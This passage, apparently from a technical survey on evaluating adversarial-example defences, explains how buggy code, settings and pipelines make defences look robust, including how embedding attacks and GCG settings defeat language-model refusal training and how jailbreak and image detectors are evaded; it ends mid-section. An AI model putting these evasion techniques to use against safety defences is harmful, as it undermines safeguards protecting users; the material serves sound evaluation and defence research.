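An attack can also fail because of faults in the tester's own program. The model's gradients may be sound, but the program discards them, steps in the wrong direction or gives the model a damaged input. These faults seldom cause an error message. The attack runs to the end and finds few adversarial examples, so the defence looks strong.

### SABRE

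In 2024, IEEE S&P, one of the top computer-security conferences, accepted a paper on SABRE, a defence that removes noise from an image before classifying it. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that some of the published results were impossible. One plot showed SABRE with more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at that bound the attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square. With ten classes, any model, with any defence, can then classify only about 10% of the images correctly.

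The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. SABRE's designers explained that the defence had removed noise from the inputs and so made them easier to classify. Carlini replied that returning the image unchanged would then have been a stronger attack than the one they used.

Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces SABRE's results to a bug in the evaluation code. The code wrapped SABRE's cleaning step in BPDA, which is meant for steps without a useful derivative. The cleaning step had a useful derivative, so the wrapper discarded a correct gradient. When Carlini changed one line to remove the wrapper, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

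The designers answered that they had released incomplete code, and added a component that the paper had not described. It rounds pixel values to a precision that depends on ε. At ε = 0.3, the code rounds to whole numbers, so every pixel becomes black or white. This can undo some perturbations. For example, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, although a grey pixel at 0.4 can still cross the threshold. To let gradients through, the code used a smooth approximation of rounding, but its gradient pointed backwards. The attack now needed BPDA, which Carlini added, again by changing one line, and he broke the defence a second time.

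After Carlini published this, the designers sent a third version that differed from the second by about 300 lines. It used hard rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, and Carlini broke it by commenting out one line. In a fourth version, the attack stepped in the wrong direction, and fixing that also took one line.

The designers said they had left the extra component out of the paper because space was limited and it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini disagreed, arguing that the paper should have described the component if it was necessary, and that the first break was still valid if it wasn't. All of the breaks came from making the existing attack work properly, not from new ideas.

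### Wrong gradients through diffusion purifiers

SABRE's faults sat in single lines. Diffusion-based purifiers, with their long chain of denoising steps, give a tester many more places to go wrong. Gradient checkpointing is exact only if the steps it recomputes match the ones that ran. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found problems in every earlier implementation, and measured several of them on a CIFAR-10 image:

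- **Mismatched clocks.** Each denoising step depends on a time value. A widely used solver stores it in one number format, while checkpointing code may track it in another, and the rounding differences add up. Over DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the error in the gradient grew as large as the gradient itself.
- **A missing path.** GDMP compares the partly cleaned image with the original input at each step and uses the difference to guide the cleaning. The input therefore affects the result by two routes, and earlier code followed only one. At GDMP's normal settings the error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.
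- **Mismatched steps.** The code for Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, ran the purifier with short time steps but computed the gradient as if they were twice as long. The error was again about as large as the gradient.

Kassis and colleagues wrote their own gradient code and repeated two published attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They counted an image as robust only if the model classified all ten purified copies correctly at every step of the attack.

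| Attack | Purifier | Robust accuracy, Wang and colleagues' code | Robust accuracy, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | DiffPure | 33.79% | 15.63% |
| DiffHammer | DiffPure | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| DiffAttack | GDMP | 37.70% | 3.91% |
| DiffHammer | GDMP | 27.54% | 7.81% |

Older results already suggested a fault in the supposedly full gradient computed by Wang and colleagues' code. PGD with that gradient left DiffPure with 36.91% accuracy, while BPDA, which uses a crude approximation, left it with 32.81%. The real gradient should have given the stronger attack, especially since BPDA suits diffusion purifiers badly because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) observes, they change even clean images considerably.

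The fault also distorted a comparison between attacks. Wang and colleagues had argued that averaging gradients over random draws, as EOT does, misdirects the attack, and that their selective method, DiffHammer, avoids this. In their own runs on DiffPure, DiffHammer beat the standard attack by 14 percentage points. Kassis and colleagues compared the two with corrected gradients, taking the majority label from ten purified copies. The standard attack left 39.45% of images correctly classified and DiffHammer left 38.28%, a difference of three images out of 256. DiffHammer was clearly worse on GDMP.

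The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds its output entirely from noise and uses the input only as a guide. The guidance is a gradient, so an attack has to differentiate it again, which standard software doesn't do by default. The published robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient path and measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 copies, or 2.73% if a single misclassified copy counts as a successful attack. A majority vote favours the defence more than the usual single purification does, so stricter scoring can't explain the fall to 25.78%.

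An exact gradient is not always much better than a good approximation. When Kassis and colleagues scored each final image on one purification, as most earlier work had done, their attack left DiffPure with 48.05% accuracy. Lee and Kim had already reached 48.28% with an approximate gradient from their shortened purifier. Liu and colleagues, who had also tried to use the exact gradient, had reported 62.11%. Under a majority vote, the gap between exact and approximate gradients was wider, with accuracies of 39.45% and 43.75%.

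Kassis and colleagues also ran an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. No purifier kept more than 3.13% accuracy against it, even with a majority vote. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on 64 images and reported 0% accuracy for two standard purifiers, though its own newer method did substantially better. These figures can't be compared with the others because the attack doesn't use the 8/255 bound.

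Kassis and colleagues checked their code by comparing each intermediate image recomputed in the backward pass with the one stored in the forward pass. The two must match exactly at every step. Any tester who uses checkpointing can run the same check with only one image.

### Libraries and settings

Many testers take their attack from a library. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same models with the same limit on queries, and found five programming errors. They scored each implementation by how closely it matched the smallest successful perturbations that any of the attacks had found, with 100% for a perfect match. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the loss function or the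 number of restarts. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) also found that the most widely used libraries return the last point of the search even if an earlier one was better.

Settings can matter just as much when the code is correct. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence that retrains a language model to divert its internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. One of its tests was an embedding attack, which directly adjusts the list of numbers that represents each token in the model (its embedding), with no limit on the size of the change. The attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests against a protected Mistral model and 9.6% against a protected Llama 3.

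Those rates looked suspiciously low, because on images an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) therefore changed three settings, without tuning any of them. They replaced plain gradient descent with steps that use only the sign of the gradient, because plain gradient descent was very sensitive to the step size. They started the search from an ordinary written instruction instead of a row of x's, because the models had given the desired opening and then gone on producing x's. They also generated a response every five steps, for a total of 20 per request, and counted the request as broken if any response was harmful.

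| Embedding attack | Success on Mistral | Success on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the clearest evidence of a settings fault, since those changes needed no extra computation. The last step also gives the attacker more tries and the judge more chances to err. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 responses the judge had marked harmful and found one mistake, on a request for which the attack had also produced responses that were harmful. Among 20 marked harmless, they found three that were harmful. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can't change embeddings, so the result applies directly only to models whose weights are public. For other models, it is a sanity check on the original evaluation.

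Attack settings can reverse the ranking of two defences, so testing with only one configuration can mislead. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) ran embedding attacks in six configurations. In one, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests against a defence called RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers. In another, it succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. The attack never succeeded on more than 2% of requests against the paper's own defence, but after the circuit-breaker case it is hard to be sure that any of the six configurations was strong enough.

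### Images on their way to the model

An attack may find a working perturbation and then lose it before scoring if any conversion of the pixel values goes wrong. An image file usually stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Attack code tends to use fractions from 0 to 1, and many networks expect values shifted by the dataset's mean and divided by its standard deviation.

If pixel values are divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 before they reach the network, a bound of 8/255, or about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1, becomes 0.125 in the network's units. A tester who enters 0.031 in the network's units allows changes of only 2/255 and will overstate the model's robustness. One who applies 0.125 to the unscaled image allows changes of 32/255 and will report "adversarial examples" that exceed the bound. A mix-up of units may also explain a result in a defence paper accepted at IEEE S&P in 2023.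 Carlini noted that the paper reported an attack success rate of about 30% for changes of 2.5 per pixel, on a scale where a change of 1 is enough to replace the whole picture.

Resizing can wipe out a perturbation. If a system halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 within a block cancel out. The attack has to start from an image of the size users upload and compute its gradient through the resizing step.

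Clipping keeps each pixel value within the range an image can hold. Without it, the attack may raise a pixel from 250 to 258, which no ordinary image file can store. Saving the image cuts the value to 255, so the real change is 5 instead of 8 and the attack may stop working. This matters a lot for handwritten digits, where most pixels are already fully black or nearly white. Clipping in the wrong place causes other errors. If the model's own code clips its input and the attack differentiates through that code, a pixel beyond the limit has zero gradient and stays there. If the code clips to the range 0 to 1 after shifting and dividing the values, every negative value becomes zero. The model may then fail because clipping has erased half the picture, and the tester will count the failure as a success for the attack.

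Saving to 8 bits rounds each value to the nearest of 256 levels. PGD with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, started from the original image, changes values by whole levels, so rounding has no effect. A random start puts the values between levels, and rounding then shifts each by up to half a level. Attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation are more easily undone by rounding. Suppose an attack spreads a total change of 0.5, measured by the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input. Each value changes by 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, or about a third of a level, so rounding restores the clean image exactly.

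Rounding can also push a valid adversarial example over the perturbation limit. Some papers give the limit as 0.031, or 7.9 pixel levels, and a change of that size rounds to 8 levels, or 0.0314. The tester should round towards the original image instead and run the model again on the result. JPEG compression also changes pixel values, so a saved adversarial example needs a lossless format such as PNG.

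### Text on its way to the model

The corresponding problem for language models is that the attack searches over tokens but users send text. Suppose a search settles on two neighbouring tokens, "un" and "happy". Written out, they form "unhappy", and the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may turn this into one token. The model then receives a sequence that the attack never tried. If D turns tokens into text and T turns text into tokens, an attack string s between the surrounding pieces of prompt p and q is usable only if

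$$T(D(p \,\Vert\, s \,\Vert\, q)) = p \,\Vert\, s \,\Vert\, q$$

where ∥ joins the pieces. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that nanoGCG, a popular implementation of GCG, makes this check on s alone. It misses cases where the last characters of s merge with the first characters of q. It also lets through some control tokens, which mark things like the start of a turn and which a user normally can't send. Beyer and colleagues recommend that attack code store its progress as text throughout.

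Invisible characters can also make an attack less successful. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token that disappears when the reply is printed. If GCG's target reply lacks this token, the attack has to overcome the high probability the model gives it. On 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, GCG succeeded on 91% with the token and 63% without it. The wording of the target reply matters as well. Most datasets use replies that begin with "Sure, here", but Beyer and colleagues found that some safety-trained models gave this opening a very low probability even for a harmless request. Such a model can look robust because the attack targets an unnatural phrase.

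The chat template is another source of error. It wraps each message in control tokens that show who is speaking, and may add a system message with standing instructions. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 with several setups that a careful researcher might choose, changing one thing at a time:

| Change from the reference setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Meta's template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights) | 77% |
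| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| nanoGCG's token filter | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With 100 requests, the standard error of a rate near 77% is about four points, so chance alone could produce the smaller differences. The nanoGCG filter made no clear difference to the overall rate here, although it can still pass individual strings that no user could send. Leaving out the system message had an effect far too large to be chance.

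A program that truncates long prompts to a fixed length may remove an attack string placed at the end. If it cuts the response short, the judge may receive an agreeable opening without the refusal that follows, or the cut may leave out harmful content that comes late. Response length changes measured success rates, and Beyer and colleagues found no agreed standard for it. They favour letting the model finish its response, as it would for a real user.

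Search and scoring may also use different sampling settings. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, while deployed chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If an attacked model starts a refusal with probability 0.6 and a harmful answer with probability 0.4, greedy decoding gives a refusal every time and the tester records a failure. A user who sends the same prompt to a deployed chatbot would get the harmful answer in about two tries out of five. If the probabilities are swapped, greedy decoding gives the harmful answer every time, and the tester records a 100% success rate for an attack that works 60% of the time.

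### The reload test

A tester can catch many of these faults by saving the attack's final input, loading it in a fresh program through the deployed pipeline, and scoring it again. For an image, the saved version is

$$\tilde{x} = \tfrac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{round}\big(255 \cdot \mathrm{clip}(x+\delta,\,0,\,1)\big)$$

The tester saves the adversarial example to a lossless file, checks that the saved version differs from the original x by at most ε, and gives the file to the system as a user would. For a language model, the tester saves plain text and sends it with the deployed template, system message, length limits and sampling settings. The score should match the one the attack recorded. If a success disappears on reloading, the cause is usually rounding, re-tokenisation, or a difference between the attacked model and the deployed one.

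Unmodified inputs should go through the same pipeline as attacked ones. If accuracy on them falls below the model's known clean accuracy, the pipeline is damaging images before any attack begins. For text, Beyer and colleagues advise comparing the model's reply with the target reply token by token, because a missing whitespace token would not be visible in the printed text.

If the defence or the model's output is random, one reload is not enough. Kassis and colleagues measured 35.16% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a single purified copy, and 17.19% when misclassifying any of ten copies counted as a failure. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* rescored its finished attacks with 32 fresh draws of the purifier's noise, and the robust accuracy of three purifiers changed by at most 2.6 points. This makes it unlikely that the attacks were merely fitted to particular draws.

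Failed attacks need reloading as well, because the program may have recorded a success as a failure. Reloading cannot make up for a poor search, however. An image from SABRE's original evaluation could be saved, loaded and scored without discrepancy, and the model would still classify it correctly because the attack had not found an effective perturbation.

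## Detectors that catch one attack's side effects

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags suspected attacks so the system can reject them. An attack on such a system may use good gradients, run on correct code and find an input within the perturbation bound that the classifier mislabels, but still fail because the detector flags that input. This failure is evidence about other attacks only if the detector responds to something they share with this one.

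A detector trained on one attack often learns to recognise that attack's side effects. FGSM, for example, moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, unless the value reaches black or white first. A detector trained on FGSM images can learn to recognise this pattern, but other attacks need not produce it. The pattern is a detector artifact, an incidental trace of one attack or dataset. If the designers then test the detector only on more FGSM images, it will flag nearly all of them and look secure against attacks that nobody has tried.

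Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC is a common summary that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

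### Three levels of attacker knowledge

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier alone, unaware that a detector exists. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both models. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method, but must train a substitute on other data and hope that attacks on it transfer to the original. A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attack fails against all three attackers, since the other two could use the same images.

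Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a target class t. It minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where Z(x')ᵢ are the logits, c sets the balance between the two parts, and κ is the margin by which the target class should win. Because there is no fixed ε, the study judged a detector partly by how much farther an image had to move to get past it.

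Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers expected, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. The perfect-knowledge attacker beat all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably, but only on simple datasets.

### The border pixels of handwritten digits

One detector used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The patterns are ordered by how much the training images vary along them, so the last ones describe variation that rarely occurs. The detector's designers noticed that adversarial examples had unusual weights on these last patterns. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and the detector caught attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

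They traced the difference to the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 by 28 frame, so these pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns were concentrated on them and accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack spreads small changes over the whole image and leaves some border pixels slightly above zero. The detector had picked up this difference, which came from the way the dataset was assembled.

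The same analysis showed no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame. Even on MNIST, the attacker could avoid detection by changing only the earlier patterns.

A related defence used this observation by giving the classifier only the first few patterns. The best version kept 25 of them and was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784. But the designers had compared it with a weak baseline, and it was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence.

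### What a stronger attack did to the detection rates

Another of the ten detectors read the internal values of an image classifier instead of its pixels. It caught 99% of attacks made with FGSM or JSMA, an older method that limits how many pixels it changes. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary photographs. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train, and the figures are for the best version they managed, so a better-trained one might have scored higher.

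Training on the stronger attack did not always help. The first stage of a third detector, which examined several layers in turn, had caught 80% of attacks from an early method with no false positives. After Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on their own adversarial examples, its first stage caught 62% of them on MNIST with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 40%. A fourth detector scored how typical an image's internal values were of the class the network assigned to it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

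Where training on the stronger attack did work, it protected against little besides that attack. A separate network trained to tell natural digits from adversarial ones recognised 98% of new examples from the same attack, made without knowledge of the detector. When the attacker took the detector into account, the attack succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

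### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who does know has two conditions to meet: the classifier must give the wrong label and the detector must not flag the image. Carlini and Wagner first merged the two models into one function with an extra class, N + 1, for "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

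Here Z_F(x) holds the classifier's N logits, and Z_D(x) is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Assuming the largest ordinary logit is positive, G chooses the extra class when Z_D(x) is positive and the classifier's own choice when Z_D(x) is negative. The attacker can then run an ordinary attack on G towards a particular wrong label, and any success fools both models. An attack without a target label could move the image into the extra class, where the system rejects it.

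This worked on several detectors but failed on one that used dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network. That detector classifies an image L times (30 in the study) with different units off and computes

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\rVert_2^2$$

where F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities in run r. U is the total variance of the probabilities. It is zero if all runs agree, and the detector flags images for which it is above a threshold τ. The attackers put U(x) − τ into G in place of Z_D(x), and the detector still caught 60% of the results.

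The problem was that U depends on probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during a search, while logits usually change by about one order of magnitude. The best value of c is roughly the inverse of the size of the loss's gradient. If that gradient is 0.001 in one region and 1 in another, c should be about 1,000 in the first and 1 in the second. Any fixed c is therefore far off in at least one region, and the search stalls. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the detector worked fairly well.

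Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss and left U out of it. They drew K versions of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary logit losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If all K versions choose the target class, a new random version probably will too, so the runs agree and U is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time but needed larger changes than before. The average distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, but the changes remained invisible. The researchers considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

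### Weights, wasted perturbation and alternating steps

The more common approach is to minimise a weighted sum, L(f, x', t) + λg(x'), where L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, g is the detector's score, and λ is a weight the attacker chooses. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains why this often fails. In ordinary PGD, clipping easily enforces the perturbation bound, so the only difficult condition, getting the wrong label, can serve as the objective. A detector adds a second difficult condition. The attack can then reduce the weighted sum by lowering a detector score that is already well below the threshold, while the classifier still gives the correct label. This uses up the permitted perturbation on a condition that was already met, which the paper calls perturbation waste.

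Even if a suitable λ exists, the attacker doesn't know it in advance, and the value that works at the start of a search may be wrong near the end. The usable range can also be narrow. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that in an attack on a detector based on planted traps, described below, λ = 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked.

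The selective attack of Bryniarski and colleagues uses one loss at each step instead of summing the classifier and detector losses. It steps against the classifier alone until the classifier gives the target label, then against the detector alone, and switches back if the label is lost. Each step therefore works on a condition that isn't yet met, and the relative size of the two gradients no longer matters. This resembles margin decomposition, which separates the two parts of the logit difference for the same reason.

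But the steps may undo each other. The orthogonal version of the attack therefore removes from each step the part that would change the other model's output. For a step on the classifier, it replaces ∇L with

$$d = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla g$$

and moves in the direction −d. Take an image with two pixels, where ∇L = (3, 4) and ∇g = (−1, 0). The plain step (−3, −4) lowers the classifier's loss but raises the detector's score. The formula gives d = (0, 4), and a small step along (0, −4) still lowers the loss while leaving the score unchanged. Steps on the detector use the same formula with the two gradients exchanged.

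They tried the orthogonal version on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the selective version on three of them. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the classifier gives the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector, set to a 5% false positive rate, doesn't flag it. The perturbation bound is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the detector examines | Data | Best attack by its designers | Selective steps | Orthogonal steps |
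|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to planted traps | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Activations in the network's dense layers | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | ImageNet | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

At the more usual bound of 0.031, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The last row needs some caution because they rebuilt that detector in different software and replaced its original classifier with a small neural network. The second row shows that the orthogonal version isn't always better. At the smaller bound, a tester who ran only that version would have missed more than half of the selective attack's successes. They also warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

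### Imitating normal logits

Even a detector based on a real regularity in how attacks behave, one that holds across datasets, can fail because attackers can avoid it. In 2019, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a statistical test that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. The logits of a natural image shift in no particular direction, while those of an adversarial image tend to shift back towards the true class, because a typical attack stops just inside the wrong class and noise partly undoes it. On CIFAR-10 the test reportedly caught 99% of attacks with 1% false positives.

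The designers had considered an attacker who knows about the test, and suggested searching for a perturbation that still works on average after adding noise. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, ran that attack at ε = 8/255. The test still caught between 49% and 88% of the resulting adversarial examples at 5% false positives, depending on the amount of noise. So the defence seemed to withstand an adaptive attack.

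However, surviving noise is only part of what the test examines. The whole pattern of logits has to look ordinary. Hosseini and colleagues therefore took natural images that the network assigns to class t and recorded their average logits without noise, h_t, and with noise, h′_t. Their attack moves an image's logits towards both averages by minimising

$$\alpha\,\lVert f(x')-h_t\rVert_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert f(x'+\delta)-h'_t\rVert_2$$

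where f gives the logits, δ is random noise and α = 0.25. The test's detection rate fell to at most 2.2% at 5% false positives. A small neural network that they had trained to spot any anomaly in the same logits, and which had done better than the test on ordinary attacks, caught at most 1.6%.

They also retrained the detector on the new attack, after which it caught 62.7% of the imitations. When they added the detector's output to the attacker's loss, the detector caught 1.7% of the resulting images. They then repeated the cycle for 25 rounds, each time attacking the current detector and training it further on 1,000 of the new adversarial examples and 1,000 natural images. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of attacks aimed at it, which was below its false positive rate on natural images, still 5%.

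Some designers have looked for pairs of tests where passing one makes it harder to pass the other. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) combined a noise test with a count of the gradient steps needed to change an image's label. An attacker can pass the noise test by pushing the image deep into the wrong class, but the image then takes many steps to leave that class. This looks suspicious because natural images usually lie close to a boundary with some other class. In the paper's experiments, attacks that got past the noise test became easier to catch with the step count.

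Their detector caught at least 49% of attacks on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate, while they measured 0% for earlier detectors. But the attack they used minimized a sum of loss terms, one for the wrong label and others for the detector's tests. They also had to approximate the step count, which has no useful derivative, by rewarding images whose label changes after one step. Both choices could weaken the search in the ways described above, so the 49% may be partly due to a weak attack.

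### Traps planted for the attacker

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planted a trace for their detector to find rather than relying on those that attacks happen to leave. During training, they added a small pattern of squares to some images and taught the network to assign those images to a chosen wrong class. This creates a trapdoor, their term for an easy route to that class, and gradient attacks tend to find it before they find the network's natural weaknesses. The defender records the network's average internal activations on images with the pattern, and the detector flags any input whose activations point in nearly the same direction.

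With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from six standard attacks on four datasets, at a 5% false positive rate. The attacks were fairly varied, and included BPDA and a gradient-free method, but all six tended to find the adversarial examples that were easiest to reach, and none was designed to avoid the trapdoors.

Carlini first minimised a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the similarity to the trap, at the original perturbation bound. This reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. The designers had tried a loss of the same form without success, and he could not explain the difference. He then alternated between the two goals, removing from each classifier step the part that would raise the similarity. The AUC fell to 0.02, which means that adversarial images were almost always less similar to the trap than natural images were. The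 work took two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final break.

Keeping the trap's signature secret doesn't help much either. Ordinary attacks fall into the trap, so an attacker can run a few and average the activations they produce to estimate the signature.

Shan and colleagues reported the attacks in their final paper and tested a repair that they described as preliminary. It compares only a random 5% of the network's neurons and can change the selection at any time. On MNIST, this cut the success rate of an attacker who knows the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a version that also used random neurons and several patterns per class, and they beat it with a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10.

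### Thresholds that failed on real conversations

In the MNIST case, the natural images were unusually clean, and the detector flagged images that weren't as attacks. A detector for language models can fail in a similar way when its baseline for normal input comes from artificial conversations. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, studied this problem with GradSafe, a jailbreak detector. GradSafe pairs a user's prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to some of the model's parameters. The score is higher when the gradient's direction is closer to the one produced by known harmful prompts.

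GradSafe scores single prompts, so the researchers extended it to conversations by scoring every run of up to three consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. The attacks were 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model over several messages. For comparison, the researchers used 183 harmless conversations written by a language model and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. The target was Llama 3.1 8B.

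| Ordinary conversations | AUC | False positive rate at the threshold set on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.74% |
| WildChat | 0.76 | 90.85% |

A threshold that looked tolerable on the synthetic data would have blocked nine in ten real conversations. The synthetic conversations were polite, stayed on everyday topics such as cooking and travel, and mostly had only two user messages. The WildChat sample matched the attacks in length and contained role-play, emotional exchanges and harmless questions on topics that safety policies cover. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of length and content, because both change. It also slightly overstates the error, because Sheta and colleagues found some jailbreak attempts in the WildChat sample and kept them as part of normal traffic.

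On the real data, scoring each message separately worked better than scoring longer runs of messages, with an AUC of 0.81. The longer runs mixed the harmful message with harmless text, which diluted its effect on the gradient. Even so, single-message scoring caught only 51% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate.

The result also depended on the attack and the model. Crescendo is an automated method that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for runs of three, so on the longer runs the detector tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary chat. Crescendo wasn't designed to evade GradSafe, but its messages are formal and neutral, and the harmful content appears mainly in the model's replies, which GradSafe doesn't take as input. On a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, even the human-written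 attacks gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.59.

### What a detector report should contain

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives. The AUC can hide poor performance at low false positive rates because it averages over all thresholds, including those that nobody would use. For example, if every attack scored higher than exactly 92% of ordinary inputs, the AUC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of ordinary inputs would catch none of the attacks.

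*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal signals. One detector, MTK, had an AUC of 0.918 on Llama 3 for a family of attacks called SAA, but caught only 0.2% of them at a nominal 5% false positive rate. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a measured false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Results at a single threshold can therefore make a detector look good or bad by accident, and a curve over the low range of false positive rates is more informative.

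The false positive rate must be measured on inputs like those the system will receive, and on examples that weren't used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, the rate on real users' prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

Papers should also report results separately for several families of attack, including some that the detector was not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD images only and tests it on four other attacks without retraining. An average over families can hide a complete failure on one, and a repair for one can weaken detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA. Detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from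 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both detection of SAA and the average for the other families, which fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

Finally, the report needs to include an attack aimed at the detector, with its loss, weights and number of steps, and the share of attempts that both fooled the model and went unflagged. Neither of the two language-model studies ran such an attack, so their detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. Attacks aimed at the detector can evade it far more often. *Learning to Verify* (2026) trained an image detector with and without examples of such attacks, then attacked each version directly at a threshold set for 5% false positives. The attacks got past the detector 99.8% of the time without that training and 53.8% of the time with it.

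## Tests that show whether a search is broken

Most of the faults described so far were found only when someone built a better attack. But testers can often tell that something is wrong before they know the cause. They can check whether the results of different attacks are consistent, look for signs of failure during the search, or give the attack a task they know has a solution.

### Five warning signs

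Athalye and colleagues listed five results that point to masked gradients:

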